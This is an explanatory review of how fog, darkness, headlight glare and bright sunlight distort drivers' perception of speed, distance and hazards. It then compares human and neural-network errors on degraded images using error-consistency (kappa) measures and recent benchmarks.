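
When a driver-assistance system warns that fog or glare is obscuring its cameras' view, the driver has to take over in the same conditions. Drivers also judge speed and distance less accurately in these conditions, and many of their errors are consistently in one direction. Suppose a driver glances ten times at a car 30 metres ahead. If the estimates scatter randomly around 30 metres with a typical error of 6 metres, which statisticians call noise, their average will typically be off by only about 2 metres (6/√10). But if fog makes the car look 25% farther away, the estimates scatter around 37.5 metres, and more glances won't correct this consistent shift, called bias. A bias can affect many drivers at once, so a whole line of cars in fog may follow too closely.

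### Speed in fog

Many people drive too fast in fog although they know they should slow down. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, proposed that drivers speed up in fog because they think they are going far more slowly than they are. This is consistent with laboratory findings that a faint pattern on a screen often seems to move more slowly than a bold one at the same speed.

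One explanation treats perceived speed as a compromise between what the eye measures and an expectation that most things move slowly. In the simplest version, the expectation is a bell curve centred on zero with spread σp, and the measurement m has a random error with spread σm. The best estimate of the speed is then

estimate = m · σp²/(σp² + σm²)

Low contrast makes the measurement noisier, so σm grows and the estimate shrinks. If σp is 60 km/h, for example, a measurement of 60 km/h becomes an estimate of 54 km/h when σm is 20 km/h and 42 km/h when σm is 40 km/h. Extra noise in the eye can therefore bias the driver's perception of speed downward.

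The experiments behind this view reduced contrast equally at every distance, as a misted windscreen does. Pretto and colleagues compared this uniform reduction with simulated fog, which reduces contrast more for distant objects, and matched the two for overall contrast. Twelve experienced drivers watched pairs of moving road scenes, each for 0.7 seconds, and chose the faster one. One scene was clear and moved at 40, 60 or 90 km/h, and a computer varied the speed of the other to find when the two seemed equally fast. Ten other drivers practised holding the same three speeds in clear visibility, then tried to reproduce them without a speedometer in each visibility condition.

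| View | Speed that looked equal to the clear scene, 12 drivers | Speed driven, 10 other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Moderate fog (30 m visibility) | 54.7 km/h | 77.3 km/h |
| Severe fog (10 m visibility) | 41.7 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Moderate uniform loss | 95.5 km/h | 93.6 km/h |
| Severe uniform loss | 95.2 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

In severe fog, a scene moving at 41.7 km/h looked as fast as a clear one at about 65 km/h. In a second experiment, drivers slowed down by 17% in fog. They sped up by 19% when contrast was reduced uniformly, which made speed look lower.

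The slower driving in fog was still far from safe. The three target speeds average 63 km/h, so the drivers were going too fast even when the view was clear, and fog only brought them closer to the target. At 70.9 km/h, a car covers the 10 metres visible in the severe fog in half a second. The simulated road was also straight and empty, with plain grass on both sides, so the drivers couldn't judge their speed from passing trees or signs.

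Pretto and colleagues attribute the reversal to where in the visual field motion remains visible. A point on the road d metres ahead of an eye h metres above the road moves through the driver's view at v·h/(d² + h²) radians per second, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At 60 km/h, with the eye 1.2 metres up, a patch of asphalt 5 metres ahead moves at 43 degrees per second and a patch 50 metres ahead at about half a degree per second. Fog first hides the distant, slow patch near the centre of view, while the near, fast patch in peripheral vision stays fairly clear. If the brain estimates speed by combining whatever motion it can see, losing the slow part raises the estimate.

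They tested this with an artificial "anti-fog" that hid the near road and left the distance clear. Ten more drivers, aiming for 60 km/h, drove at 67.9 km/h in clear view, 53.1 in fog and 104.4 in anti-fog. This is strong evidence that the distribution of contrast matters more than its total amount. But Culham (2012) pointed out in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog* that near parts of the road are also lower in the field of view. The difference could therefore depend on distance or height in the view rather than on central and peripheral vision.

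A later experiment with pedestrians is hard to explain with the central-peripheral account. Sudkamp and Souto (2023), in *The effect of contrast on pedestrians’ perception of vehicle speed*, showed people a car approaching along a simulated road, as if they were waiting to cross. The observer stood still, so no road surface streamed past in peripheral vision, but both biases reappeared. Among the 80 participants in the analysis, a car in light fog at 46.5 km/h looked as fast as one at 49.3 km/h in clear view. With uniform contrast loss, the car had to travel at 53.5 km/h to look that fast.

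Sudkamp and Souto suggest that people may rely on the last part of the approach, when the car has emerged from the fog and its image moves faster across the retina. That should make the bias larger in denser fog, but they found no significant bias there, so the cause is unsettled. The size of the bias may matter more for road safety than its cause. In the light fog, with an optical range of about 150 metres, the bias was only 6%, so the large effects Pretto and colleagues found in 10-metre fog may be a poor guide to ordinary foggy mornings.

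Drivers do slow down on real roads. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, low visibility reduces average speeds on American freeways by 10 to 12%. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a 12% reduction shortens it by 23%, but fog can reduce how far drivers see by much more. Even without misjudging their speed, drivers can deliberately slow down and still go too fast for the distance they can see.

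### Distance and following too closely

Fog also makes objects look farther away. In clear air, distant hills look paler than near ones, and people use this fading, called aerial perspective, as a cue to distance. Fog fades a car at 30 metres as much as clear air fades something much farther away.

Most of the earlier evidence comes from a French research group that asked people in a fog chamber to state distances aloud. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants' estimates were 20 to 30% higher in fog than in clear air by day, and as much as 55 to 60% higher at night. At night, fog and darkness hide the outline of the car ahead and the road leading up to it, leaving little besides its rear lights to judge distance by.

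These percentages compare fog with clear weather and do not measure error against the true distance. In a 1967 experiment that Dong and colleagues describe, people judged a disc 18.3 metres away to be 10.9 metres away in clear air and 21.9 metres away in fog. The estimate in fog was twice as large but closer to the true distance. The change is still a problem for drivers, because they learn in clear weather what a safe gap looks like.

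Dong and colleagues suspected that spoken numbers exaggerate the effect. In a virtual-reality headset, they placed a ball in fog on one side of the observer and asked the observer to move a second ball, in clear air on the other side, to the same distance. One of their three experiments, with 20 participants, gave these increases over the clear-air setting (the optical ranges follow from the fog densities they used):

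| Optical range | Ball at 15 m | 25 m | 35 m | 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 75 m | 2% | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| 50 m | 5% | 20% | 25% | 26% |

The effect was largest, at 25.7%, in fog that removed about 93% of the contrast of a ball 45 metres away, and it nearly disappeared in the lightest fog. This suggests that distance errors matter mainly when the car ahead is already close to the limit of visibility.

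The results may not apply directly to roads. All 60 participants in the three experiments were between 18 and 23, 49 were women, and they judged stationary balls in grey fog. Dong and colleagues also scaled the balls so that each covered the same angle in the observer's view. A driver knows roughly how large a car is and can use its apparent size to judge distance, which should reduce the error by day. The earlier work used real fog but spoken estimates, so the two sets of results could differ because of the equipment, the fog or the method of reporting.

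Even a moderate error can shorten the gap between cars. A driver at 80 km/h might keep a gap that looks like 40 metres, or 1.8 seconds. If fog makes distances look 25% longer, the real gap is 32 metres, or 1.4 seconds. At night, with a 57% error, it is about 25 metres, or 1.1 seconds. This would explain why people follow too closely without feeling reckless.

A driver may also follow closely on purpose, because the car ahead shows where the road goes. In fog with an optical range of 100 metres, the car ahead keeps 30% of its contrast at 40 metres and 55% at 20 metres, so following closely makes it easier to see but leaves less room to brake. A display of the measured gap would correct a misjudged distance, but it might not persuade a driver to drop back if they are afraid of losing sight of the lights ahead.

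Before braking, a driver also has to judge how soon a collision would happen. In *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired* (Hecht, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), 24 people watched an object approach for one second and then vanish, and pressed a button when they thought it would have hit them. They pressed later when a uniform pale veil covered the scene and earlier when their vision was blurred. Simulated snowfall also led to earlier responses in a second experiment. A misted windscreen might therefore delay braking, and blurred vision might make a driver brake sooner than necessary.

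Fog could delay the response too. If it raised perceived distance by 25% and perceived closing speed by 6%, a driver who divided distance by speed would overestimate the time left by 18%. But people can also judge that time from how quickly an object's image grows, without estimating distance or speed, so the true error in fog may be smaller.

### Steering and recognition at night

Darkness affects some visual abilities much more than others. Leibowitz, Owens and Post (1982) argued in *Nighttime Driving and Visual Degradation* that this makes drivers overconfident at night. Drivers stay in their lane by using large, coarse features across the visual field, such as the edges of the road, but they need fine detail near the centre of view to recognise a pedestrian. Low light removes much of the detail but leaves the coarse features usable, so drivers can still stay on course even as they become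 worse at recognising hazards.

Drivers also get misleading feedback. They notice a steering error within a second or two because the car drifts. But a driver who fails to notice a pedestrian on the verge usually passes without hitting them and never learns of the mistake. After many such nights, the driver has plenty of evidence that they steer well and almost none that they fail to see pedestrians.

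In *Effects of luminance, blur, and age on nighttime visual guidance*, Owens and Tyrrell (1999) used a driving simulator to test whether steering and visual acuity, the ability to resolve fine detail, are affected differently by poor viewing conditions. Narrowing the visual field disrupted steering but not acuity, while extreme blur and low light reduced acuity but did not disrupt steering. In a second experiment, older drivers steered worse as the light fell, but younger drivers did not. The results support the claim that drivers can still steer well in the dark, at least when they are young. They support the claim about overconfidence only indirectly, since poor acuity doesn't show what drivers believe about their own sight.

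Drivers who are overconfident in poor light may not slow down enough. *Blind haste* (de Bellis, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1.2 million vehicle movements recorded by hidden speed monitors on 71 streets in Zurich, with limits of 30 or 50 km/h. For each street and hour, it compared the share of vehicles more than 5 km/h over the limit with the light level. The average share was 18.3% at night and 14.0% by day. Darker hours also had more speeding among measurements taken only between noon and 1 p.m., so late-night drivers cannot be the whole explanation. In fog, the share was about 7 percentage points higher than in clear conditions.

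Light explained only about 2% of the variation in speeding between streets and hours, and fog about 0.2%. When de Bellis and colleagues allowed each street to have its own usual level of speeding and its own response to light, the estimated effect of light fell by about four-fifths, though it remained statistically significant. Much of the original association may therefore reflect which streets the city monitored in darker weeks. The fog records came from three-hourly readings at the airport, about 8 kilometres north of the city centre, so some streets recorded as foggy may have been clear.

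The study also can't show why drivers sped. De Bellis and colleagues favour the idea that low contrast makes speed feel lower, but they acknowledge that alcohol, tiredness and a different mix of drivers probably contribute at night. They also cite a closed-road test in which drivers slowed down when contrast was uniformly reduced and they couldn't see the speedometer. People who notice that they can't see well may compensate or overcompensate for a misleading sense of speed, but they may not notice in dim but ordinary city light.

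### Headlight glare

A cataract clouds the eye's lens, so more light from oncoming headlamps scatters inside the eye. In *Impact of Oncoming Headlight Glare With Cataracts*, Hwang, Tuccar-Burak and colleagues (2018) measured how this delays drivers in detecting pedestrians. They added bright lamps to a driving simulator so that the glare moved with the oncoming cars, and asked drivers to sound the horn when they saw a pedestrian crossing or walking along the road. Five people with normal vision, aged 28 to 39, drove with clear lenses, blurring lenses and lenses that imitated a mild cataract. Five patients with real cataracts, aged 64 to 75, drove without added lenses.

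| Drivers and lenses | Mean response without glare | Mean response with glare |
|---|---|---|
| Normal vision, clear lenses | 1.27 s | 1.59 s |
| Normal vision, blurring lenses | 1.76 s | 2.70 s |
| Normal vision, imitation cataract | 1.23 s | 3.40 s |
| Cataract patients | 1.81 s | 3.77 s |

Without glare, the imitation cataract made no difference to response time. With glare, drivers wearing it took an average of 2.2 seconds longer to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 30 metres. Glare also raised the number of pedestrians they missed from one to twelve. Blurring lenses, which Hwang and colleagues chose to reduce acuity by a similar amount, caused a much smaller delay in glare, so scattered light was probably responsible for the longer delay with the imitation cataract.

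Drivers with normal vision and clear lenses did well on average, but their response time rose from 1.17 to 2.57 seconds when a pedestrian crossed from the left, from behind the oncoming headlamps. Hwang and colleagues counted a response as late if it took more than 1.7 seconds, which left too little time to stop. For pedestrians crossing from the left or walking on the driver's side, glare increased the share of late responses from 5 to 19% with clear lenses and from 11 to 44% with the imitation cataract.

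The comparison between the patients and the other drivers mixes the effects of cataracts and age. One 75-year-old patient accounted for 62% of the patients' misses in glare. But glare delayed the patients by about as much as it delayed the younger people with imitation cataracts, which suggests that scatter explains much of the patients' difficulty. All the drivers knew that pedestrians would appear and that they had to spot them. Without that warning, people on an ordinary drive would presumably respond later.

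Police rarely record headlight glare as a cause of crashes. Brumbelow (2025), in *Headlight glare in police-reported crash data*, examined 23.8 million crashes in 11 American states and found glare recorded in 0.1 to 0.2% of those at night, and in 2.3% of those when the sun was up but less than 20 degrees above the horizon. Drivers may blame glare to avoid admitting another mistake, or may never realise that it hid something, so the true shares could be lower or higher.

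Too little light seems to cause many more crashes than too much. Brumbelow cites an earlier study in which cars whose headlights had the best visibility rating had 19% fewer single-vehicle night crashes per mile than cars with the worst rating. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published both the glare study and the ratings, so it has some interest in the conclusion that brighter headlights have done no harm. Even so, glare would have to be about a hundred times more common than police records indicate to match the effect of poor visibility.

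Brumbelow also cites experiments in which drivers overestimated how much glare impaired them, and other work in which they underestimated how much light they needed to avoid an obstacle at their speed. Drivers may complain about glare and still go too fast for their own headlights, because glare is unpleasant and hard to ignore, whereas they feel no discomfort from an unlit pedestrian beyond the headlights' reach.

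Glare may affect steering more than darkness does. In over half of 220 Ohio police narratives that described headlight glare at night, a car left its lane, usually to the right. A dazzled driver may look away from the headlights and steer in the same direction, or lose sight of the lane markings. The theory that drivers can still steer well in poor light therefore seems to apply less well when a bright light is in view.

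### Crashes in bright sunlight

Good visibility might also lead to errors. In *Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight*, Redelmeier and Raza (2017) studied 11,539 patients admitted to Canada's largest trauma hospital after crashes between 1995 and 2014. They compared the weather during each crash with the weather at the same place and hour one week before and one week after, which keeps the road, season and day of the week constant. There was bright sunlight, meaning daylight with clouds over less than half the sky, during 2,487 crashes, compared with 2,264 of the earlier control hours and 2,254 of the later ones. The risk of a life-threatening crash was therefore 16% higher in bright sunlight (95% confidence interval 9 to 24%).

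Redelmeier and Raza suggest that sunlight causes roughly the opposite illusion to fog. It sharpens distant scenery and makes it look closer, which may make the car seem to move slowly, so the driver accelerates. They had no speed records, so this is a guess. Low-sun glare can't account for the whole effect, because the increase was strongest in the early afternoon.

More people may be out on sunny days. Redelmeier and Raza argue against this explanation by showing that the effect was not limited to weekends or summer, but they had no count of traffic at the crash sites. The largest increase was among pedestrians and people in miscellaneous incidents, as one would expect if sunshine brought more people onto the streets. The study is good evidence that serious crashes are somewhat more common in bright sunlight, but weak evidence that a visual illusion causes them.

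### Age, eyesight and attention

The speed and distance biases in fog appear in young adults with normal eyesight. Pretto and colleagues' drivers were between 21 and 35, and Dong and colleagues' participants were younger. Neither study tested older people, so it is unclear whether the biases grow with age.

The effects of glare and darkness vary much more from person to person. In Brumbelow's matched comparisons of night crashes, 70-year-olds were about twice as common among drivers with recorded glare as among those without it, and 80-year-olds were about four times as common. Age is an imperfect guide to who is affected, because only some older drivers have cataracts or other eye diseases.

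Standard licence tests can miss these differences. They usually measure how well people read black letters on a bright background, and sometimes the width of their visual field. *Assessment of visual function under various lighting conditions* notes that they leave out contrast sensitivity, low light and glare. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, lenses that imitated a cataract reduced acuity only to about 20/35, still good enough for an unrestricted licence in Massachusetts, where they did the study. In *Contrast Sensitivity and Night Driving in Older People*, contrast sensitivity and the ability to read faint letters predicted how well people recognised hazards in a night-driving simulator, but ordinary acuity did not. That is a reason to add a contrast test, although it doesn't show that adding one would prevent crashes.

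About one in three older drivers limits or gives up night driving because of worries about glare and poor vision, according to *Visual Function and Driving Performance Under Different Lighting Conditions in Older Drivers*. This reduces older drivers' night crashes, but not necessarily the risk per kilometre for those who still drive at night. Drivers aged 65 and over have the highest rate of fatal night crashes per kilometre of any age group above 25. Frailty partly explains this rate, because older people are more likely to die in crashes that younger people would survive.

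A driver's attention varies from hour to hour. An attentive driver can correct a misleading sense of speed by checking the speedometer, and can measure the gap to the car ahead by counting the seconds between the two cars passing the same post. A tired or distracted driver is more likely to rely on how the speed and the gap feel. Slow detection is harder to correct by effort, because even an attentive driver can't see a pedestrian whose contrast is too low.

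### American crashes in low visibility

Between 2019 and 2023, an average of 32,871 crashes a year in the United States happened in low visibility, according to the Federal Highway Administration. They injured an average of 11,292 people and killed 488 each year. The category includes fog, smoke, dust and blowing snow, but not ordinary darkness or glare. Bad weather of all kinds was involved in 744,911 crashes and 3,807 deaths a year, so about 4% of weather-related crashes and 13% of the deaths happened in low visibility.

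Crashes in low visibility killed about 15 people per 1,000 crashes, compared with about 5 in rain and about 7 in crashes of all kinds. This could be because a driver who sees a stopped car too late hits it at a higher speed. But places where fog and dust are common may also have faster roads or slower access to hospitals, and the national totals don't separate these causes.

The counts also don't show how risky it is to drive in fog, because they don't include the distance people drive in it. About 0.54% of all American crashes happened in low visibility. If people drive 0.54% of their total distance in low visibility, the risk of a crash per kilometre is average. If they drive half that share, the risk is double the average, and if they drive 1%, it is about half the average. Culham cites statistics suggesting that fog doubles the risk of an accident, but the federal figures can't confirm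 this.

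## Do people and networks fail on the same degraded images?

Fog makes drivers misjudge speed and distance, and it makes a detector trained on clear images miss pedestrians whose outlines are still visible. These errors have different causes, but drivers and detectors may still miss the same pedestrians. Both will probably miss someone in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, because the coat and hedge have so little contrast in fog. Researchers measure how much such errors overlap by showing people and networks the same images and comparing their answers image by image. Nearly all of this work uses photographs of single objects rather than road scenes.

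### Measuring shared errors

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Suppose A and B each classify 100 images and get 80 right, and both are wrong on 8:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 68 | 12 |
| A wrong | 12 | 8 |

They are both right or both wrong on 76 images, so their observed agreement is 0.76. Much of that would occur even if their errors were unrelated, because both are usually right. If A is right with probability p1 and B with probability p2, independent observers are both right in p1·p2 of cases and both wrong in (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so

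expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

For A and B this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The excess of observed over expected agreement is 0.08, and the largest excess possible is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. Error consistency is the ratio of the two:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement) = 0.08/0.32 = 0.25

κ would be 1 if A and B made all 20 of their errors on the same images, 0 if they shared 4 errors, the number expected by chance, and negative if they shared fewer than 4.

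Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same overlap. Suppose A and B each get 20 of 100 images wrong, and κ = 0.25. B would copy 25 of A's results, including 5 errors. In the other 75 images, independent errors would coincide 3 times (75 × 0.2 × 0.2), making 8 shared errors in all.

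The same reasoning gives the number of pedestrians that a driver and a network both miss. If each misses a share q, the share that both miss is

q² + κ·q(1 − q)

If a person and a network each miss 10 of 100 pedestrians and their errors are independent, they would be expected to miss one pedestrian in common. With a κ of 0.25, that number rises to about three.

Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. Suppose a person is right on 95 of 100 images and a network on 75. Even if the network fails on all five images the person gets wrong, observed agreement is 0.80, expected agreement is 0.725, and κ is 0.27. If the person makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the network does. A low κ can therefore mean that two observers fail on different images, or that one of them fails much more often.

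κ also ignores what the wrong answers were. A second measure, misclassification agreement, takes only the images that both observers got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong label, again corrected for chance. If a person and a network both fail to recognise a bear, κ counts a shared error whether they both answer "dog" or one answers "dog" and the other "truck". Misclassification agreement separates the two cases.

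### The 2017 experiments

In 2017, people recognised degraded images much better than networks did. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed people photographs for 200 milliseconds each, followed at once by a burst of visual noise, and asked them to sort each photograph into one of 16 everyday categories. Five people took the noise test and five took the contrast test. Without noise added to the photographs, the best of three well-known networks, VGG-16, was right 90% of the time and the people 80%. A moderate amount of added noise lowered the network's accuracy to 44% and the people's only to 75%.

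The results were less one-sided for low contrast, which is closer to the effect of fog. People outperformed two of the networks but not VGG-16, which was still right 17.5% of the time at 1% contrast, when the people were guessing.

Geirhos and colleagues also compared the categories that people and networks confused, giving people noisier images so that both had the same accuracy. The confusions were similar on easy images and grew steadily less alike as noise increased. At a noise level where people were still right almost half the time, one network labelled 92% of all images "bottle" and VGG-16 labelled 62.5% of them "dog", whereas people who couldn't recognise an image spread their guesses over the categories. A pedestrian detector also has a default output, which is no detection.

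Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, compared 15 people with neural networks on photographs of ten dog breeds. People were more accurate on blurred and noisy images, even when the networks had been trained on the same distortion, and there was little correlation between human and network errors. Blur reduced people's accuracy more than noise did, and the opposite was true of the networks.

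Dodge and Karam's participants outperformed the specially trained networks, whereas in the 2018 experiment on training with distorted images, the specialised networks did better than people. Viewing time may explain part of the difference. Dodge and Karam's participants worked at their own pace with example photographs of each breed on screen, while those in 2018 saw each image for a fifth of a second. Dodge and Karam also had only 250 photographs for adapting their networks to the ten breeds.

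### LAION-C

By 2025 the best networks matched people, even on LAION-C's unfamiliar distortions. Li and colleagues designed six distortions, each at five strengths, and tested 58 vision models and 19 university students on them. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had 2 more seconds to pick one of 16 categories. They completed 11,400 trials in all.

These accuracies are averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would give 6.25%. EVA-G had the highest overall score of any network, and ResNet-50 is an older design.

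| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (tiles replaced by small photographs of similar colour) | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched (strips shifted sideways, colours offset) | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines (picture redrawn in short strokes) | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard (alternate squares brightened and darkened) | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 23.4% |
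| Geometric shapes (picture covered with stars, circles and squares) | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers (picture covered with patches of other photographs) | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

The best-person figures come from different people, because each student saw only two of the distortions. EVA-G leads overall because of its results on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. The best people matched or slightly beat it on the other three distortions, and they beat every network on the strongest vertical lines. When Li and colleagues trained one network further on the six distortions, its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers, so missing information doesn't explain the human errors.

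Some of the networks' success probably came from the background. The stickers covered 66% to 92% of the object, depending on strength, and Li and colleagues suspect that the networks used the background that was still visible. This would help less in fog, where the background fades before the pedestrian does.

Networks and people differed much more in their errors than in their accuracy. Li and colleagues report a κ between networks and people of 0 to 0.4 in their text, but 0.15 to 0.45 in the caption to the plotted values. They conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

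That conclusion is plausible, but LAION-C can't fully support it. Only one person saw each image, so κ between people can't be calculated, and it might also have been only 0.4. Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can be. On the checkerboard images, EVA-G was right 97.2% of the time and the average person 53.1%. Even if people also got wrong every image that EVA-G did, κ would be only 0.06. The low κ on these images reflects how rarely the network failed, which would be an advantage in a car.

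### Uncertainty in κ

An estimate of κ is imprecise because it depends on fairly few shared errors. For A and B, with 8 shared errors in 100 images, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.47. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.18 to 0.32.

Researchers had usually published κ without a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues calculated intervals for model-vs-human, a widely used benchmark from 2021 in which 52 networks and typically four to six people classified 17 sets of altered images. They drew random samples from the recorded answers, with replacement, and recalculated κ for each sample. The main finding, that people's errors overlap more with each other's than with any network's, still held. But the intervals of networks next to each other in the ranking always overlapped. On Brain-Score, another public ranking,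 any of the top ten networks could have been the second most human-like.

Rankings from the resampled data had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the original, so networks far apart in the list probably do differ. The gap between people and networks is probably real too, but its size is less certain. Two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a network do, which alone allows κ to reach higher values between people.

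Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, at a difficulty where observers are right about 75% of the time. By that standard, many experiments with people are too small. With 400 images, the interval around a κ of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide, about as large as the gap between people and networks in the benchmark.

### Light and heavy distortion

A single average can also hide changes with difficulty. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed 14 of the benchmark's 17 image sets, grading each distortion by how hard it was for people. They converted human accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), subtracted the mean for undistorted photographs (2.14, or 89% correct) and divided by the standard deviation for those photographs (0.28). If people got 75% right under some level of blur, that level would score (1.10 − 2.14)/0.28 = −3.7, and a level of noise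 with the same score would count as equally hard.

The scores fell into four groups. In the easiest group, people did about as well as on undistorted photographs, and in the hardest they were guessing, so Xu and colleagues compared networks only in the two groups between. They tested 31 networks of three kinds:

| | Moderately hard images | Very hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Errors most like people's | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
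| Errors least like people's | Vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, while vision transformers cut it into patches and compare the patches with one another. The reversal may occur because convolutional networks rely heavily on texture. Mild distortion leaves both texture and shape usable, so relying on either gives similar answers, but heavy distortion removes the texture. The networks also differed in their training data, so their design may not be the cause. If the pattern held on roads, a detector whose errors resembled a driver's in light fog might make quite different errors from the driver's in dense fog.

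No network in the study agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other, whether agreement was measured by κ or by a combination of κ and misclassification agreement. On moderately hard images, people tended to fail on the same ones and often gave the same wrong answer. On very hard images, their errors varied more from person to person.

Low contrast, the distortion most like fog, was an exception. Even at 5% contrast, people agreed unusually well about which images they could recognise, though they rarely agreed on a wrong label. Agreement between convolutional networks and people (κ) fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise but stayed higher under low contrast. This suggests that a loss of contrast makes the same objects hard to recognise for both people and networks. If so, a passenger watching the foggy road would notice fewer of the objects a driver misses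 than if their errors were independent, and a camera network might share more of the driver's misses in fog than on a noisy night image.

### Silhouettes and newer models

Most of the networks that Xu and colleagues tested were several years old. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 recent commercial ones, on tasks from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people group what they see into wholes. One task was to classify black silhouettes of objects, again into 16 categories. In an earlier study, ten people had classified the same 80 silhouettes with 71.9% accuracy, and κ between pairs of them averaged 0.489.

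| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people. Of these, the first four in the table also reached the average agreement (κ) between people. The other 30 stayed below it, and newer versions were not always closer to it, as with the two Claude Opus models.

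With only 80 images, differences between individual models are very uncertain. Agreement between pairs of people varied from a κ of 0.15 to 0.81, so "human-like" covers a wide range. The silhouettes and the human answers had been public since 2019, and some models may have been trained on them. Similarity to people on one task also predicted little about similarity on others. Correlations between the models' rankings on different grouping tasks, such as picking the odd colour out of three, ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

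Silhouettes are relevant to driving because a person in a dark coat in fog looks much like one, though fainter than these, which were solid black on white. A model that fails on the same silhouettes as people might therefore also miss some of the same things they miss in fog, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

Making a network more robust does not necessarily make its errors more like people's. An adversarial example is an image altered so that a network misclassifies it, with changes too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore such changes, and earlier studies found that this training makes networks resemble biological vision in some respects.

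Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two such networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, ten per picture. Each of the four networks used to create the pictures agreed with people only 49 to 51% of the time, which is chance level, on the pictures designed to split it from another network. Each person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people 85 to 87% of the time.

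That test is harsh because it is designed to find each network's weak points. A fairer test used 17 other adversarially trained networks that had not been used to generate the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Pairs of networks agreed only 67.2% of the time, so the networks didn't share a single non-human way of classifying the pictures.

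These percentages are raw agreement, and guessing would give 50%. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, they become 0.35 for networks with people and 0.63 for people with each other. Neither figure measures error consistency, because a generated picture that is half lion and half race car has no correct answer. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures on which networks disagreed, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary or foggy photographs.

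### Viewing time

Many of the laboratory comparisons showed people each image only briefly. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this with 960 questions about images and 153 participants. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models beat people's score with the brief view, but only six beat their score with unlimited time.

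People's errors also became more consistent when they had more time to look, with κ between one person and the majority of the others rising from 0.37 to 0.63. Hurried people make more random errors, which no network could match, so a short viewing time also lowers κ between people and networks.

People also perceive less fine detail when they see an image only briefly. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the images for a network but left the human data unchanged. On the 2021 benchmark, where people had seen each image for 200 milliseconds, the network's agreement with people (κ) rose from 0.28 to 0.37, halving the remaining gap to the agreement between people. The blur that worked best roughly matched the loss of detail in human vision at such short viewing times. Some of the apparent difference between human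 and network vision therefore comes from how much detail each had available.

The blur experiment also shows why a higher κ is not necessarily better. Blurring a car's camera image to make the detector's errors more human would discard detail that could reveal a distant pedestrian. It would also make the driver and the detector more likely to miss the same pedestrians. Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors are preferable because people can predict and understand them better. This argument has some merit for driver assistance. A driver who expects the system to fail when people do may watch more closely in those conditions, but is also least able to help in them.

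### From photographs to roads

All these experiments used still images, whereas a driver sees a moving scene. At 50 km/h, a car takes 1.8 seconds to go from 50 metres to 25 metres from a pedestrian, and a camera recording 30 frames per second takes 54 pictures. If the driver and the network miss the pedestrian in different frames, both may still detect the pedestrian in time. If both miss the pedestrian in all 54 frames, the result is one dangerous error, which a frame-by-frame analysis would count as 54.

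The laboratory task also leaves out the errors that matter most on a road, which are failures to notice an object at all. A participant who must choose one of 16 categories already knows that an object is there, and it usually fills much of the picture, whereas a driver has to detect it, often while attending to something else. The task also counts confusing a car with a truck as an error, though this hardly matters to a driver who brakes for either.

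κ could measure shared misses on a road if researchers treated each real pedestrian as one item that an observer either finds or doesn't. False alarms are harder to include, because there is no fixed list of places where a pedestrian might wrongly appear. One solution is to ask only whether a frame contains a pedestrian, and to include plenty of empty frames.

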